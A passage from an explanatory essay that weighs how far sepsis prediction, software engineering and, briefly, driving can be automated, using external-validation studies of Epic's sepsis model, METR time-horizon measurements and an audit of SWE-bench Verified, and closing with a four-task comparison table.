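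Driving can therefore be automated for a taxi service in mapped cities with mild weather, and already has been. The evidence doesn't yet cover driving anywhere in any weather, which is what a car's owner would want. Monitoring will also get harder. IIHS says that the federal reporting system needs improvement, and that its own researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company chooses to publish its driverless mileage.

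### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Early antibiotics save lives, so it could be very valuable to warn doctors a few hours before they would otherwise notice the condition. Hospitals hold millions of electronic records, so the task seems well suited to machine learning.

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that regularly updates a sepsis score for each patient, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

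At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. These alerts matter most to a hospital, because the other correct alerts gave doctors little information that they had not already acted on.

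The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures has more than one likely cause. Michigan's patients and routines differed from those of the hospitals that supplied the training data, which is ordinary distribution shift. Epic also defined sepsis differently from the Michigan study, relying partly on billing codes and on when doctors intervened, so the model had in part learned to predict what doctors would do.

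A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), supports this explanation. It tested the model on scores from different periods of the patient's stay. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients well. With scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, its AUC was 0.62. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for infection in the blood, it did no better than guessing. A blood culture is a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, and it leaves traces in the record, which the model apparently used as a shortcut. Unlike the hospital token on an X-ray, this shortcut works at every hospital, so the model would pass a test on held-out sites even though the information arrives too late to be useful.

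In 2022 Epic released a second version with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. This was a sensible response to both problems, since local training reduces the shift between hospitals and a better definition removes some of the dependence on doctors' decisions. Each hospital still has to check whether the new version finds patients whom doctors would have missed.

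Libnanews describes a Japanese study from October 2026 of 35,702 hospital stays with a general anaesthetic at three hospitals. The researchers trained models to predict complications using data from two of the hospitals, tested them unchanged on the third, and then rotated the hospitals. Adding data from the operation raised one model's AUC from 0.791 to 0.817. But that data doesn't exist until the operation has started, so it can't help anyone decide whether to operate. All three hospitals also belong to one university's network, so this is an easier test than moving the models to a different health system.

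A model can also rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. In 2019, researchers in New Zealand used data from 360,140 patients to test a British score that estimates the risk of death after surgery. Its ranking was excellent, with an AUC of 0.906, but its probabilities didn't match the local death rate. The score is a statistical formula, not a neural network, but any risk model can have the same problem.

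This fault is often easy to repair. Suppose a model gives a large group of patients a 20% risk of a complication, but only 10% of them have it. The odds should have been 0.11 instead of 0.25, so the hospital can multiply all the model's odds by 0.44. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 31%. A few hundred local outcomes may be enough to estimate the factor. The repair doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't help a model like Epic's first version, which ranked them poorly.

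Sepsis is also a less stable domain than it looks, because hospitals change their treatments, laboratory equipment and forms. The alerts also change the data once they are in use. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, and a model retrained on such records would learn to stop raising the alerts that work. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by first recording the model's scores for a few months without showing them to anyone.

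On this evidence, a hospital should not let a sepsis model make decisions. It could use one to prompt a nurse to look at a patient, provided that it has tested the model on its own records, using only information available before anyone suspected an infection. The model would then defer to a clinician in every case. But clinicians have limited attention, and a model whose alerts are wrong seven times out of eight would quickly exhaust it.

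### Software engineering

Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with its history of corrections, and a set of tests can check code in seconds. The rules of a programming language are fixed for any given version, but the conditions in which it is used vary. Each company has its own code and habits, and customers change their minds.

Translating a program into another programming language is especially well suited to automation. When the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved it to Rust in July 2026, the old version already defined the right behaviour in nearly every situation, and its tests could check the new version. Most projects start without such a complete description of what the program should do.

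METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. With h for this horizon and t for the length of a task, the curve is

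$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. These two numbers give a k of about 0.58. The model should then complete 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. If the same curve held for very short tasks, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR's data can't confirm a figure that far from the middle of the curve, but the calculation shows why a long 50% horizon doesn't mean that a company can leave a model alone for that long.

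Horizons have grown quickly since. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. The estimates also depend on the method. A new set of tasks in January 2026 raised the figure for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly self-contained and scored automatically, so they leave out much of what makes work in a large company slow.

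Automatic scoring also has faults. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted test of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from public projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because a test required details missing from the problem description. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure to the problems raises it, so no fixed adjustment can correct the published scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

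Code can also pass tests without being ready to use. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when people who knew the projects read a sample of the solutions, they found none that was ready to use unchanged. Some lacked documentation or tests of their own, and others were hard to read. Later models write better code, but tests still check behaviour that somebody thought of in advance, while reviewers also consider whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code.

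This makes review the likely constraint as writing code gets faster. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and a model cuts the writing to half an hour. The work per change falls from five hours to an hour and a half, but a team with ten hours a day for reviewing can still approve only ten changes a day. Field evidence is consistent with this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The study doesn't isolate review as the cause. Deciding what to build also takes time, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

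A team can reduce the amount of reviewing by sorting changes according to what could go wrong. A layout mistake on an internal page does little harm and the team can undo it within minutes, but a mistake in code that handles payments or deletes data may be permanent. Better tests also reduce reviewing, because people no longer have to check for the properties that the tests cover, but somebody has to write those tests independently of the model that writes the code.

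Writing code to a clear specification with good tests is therefore largely automatable now, and models will probably take on longer tasks of this kind. People still have to decide what the program should do and take responsibility for releasing it, so software engineering as a whole is not largely automatable.

### The four tasks compared

The tasks differ most in how people discover errors. A forecaster learns the correct answer within days, whatever anyone does about the forecast. A failed test reveals a programming error at once, but code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for a year. A driving company sees every crash, but serious ones are so rare that it needs many millions of miles to measure their rate. A hospital that acts on a sepsis alert may never find out whether the alert was right. Ranking the tasks by how easily people can discover errors matches the verdicts better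 than ranking them by the amount of data, since hospitals have plenty of records.

| Question | Weather | Driving | Sepsis | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shifts? | A warming climate brings new extremes | Cities, weather, roadworks | Patients, treatments, record-keeping | Each company's code and customers' wishes |
| Is the domain stable? | Yes, apart from slow drift | Mostly, within one city | Less so, and alerts change the outcomes | The languages are, the requirements aren't |
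| Is there enough relevant data? | Decades of global records, but few deep extremes | Hundreds of millions of miles, almost none in snow | Many records, but unreliable labels and timing | Plenty of code and automatic tests, little on unstated needs |
| How did it do in tests? | Better than physics on average and on record heat, mixed on wind | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries in five areas | Epic's first version missed 67% of cases | Half of tasks lasting at least 16 hours, with much lower reliability on real projects possible |
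| What is deferred? | Dangerous events on which the models disagree | Untested conditions, and confusing scenes | Every decision | Requirements, risky changes, final approval |
| Verdict | Automate routine forecasts and keep the physical model | Automate within tested areas | Use only as a locally tested prompt | Automate well-specified coding with review |
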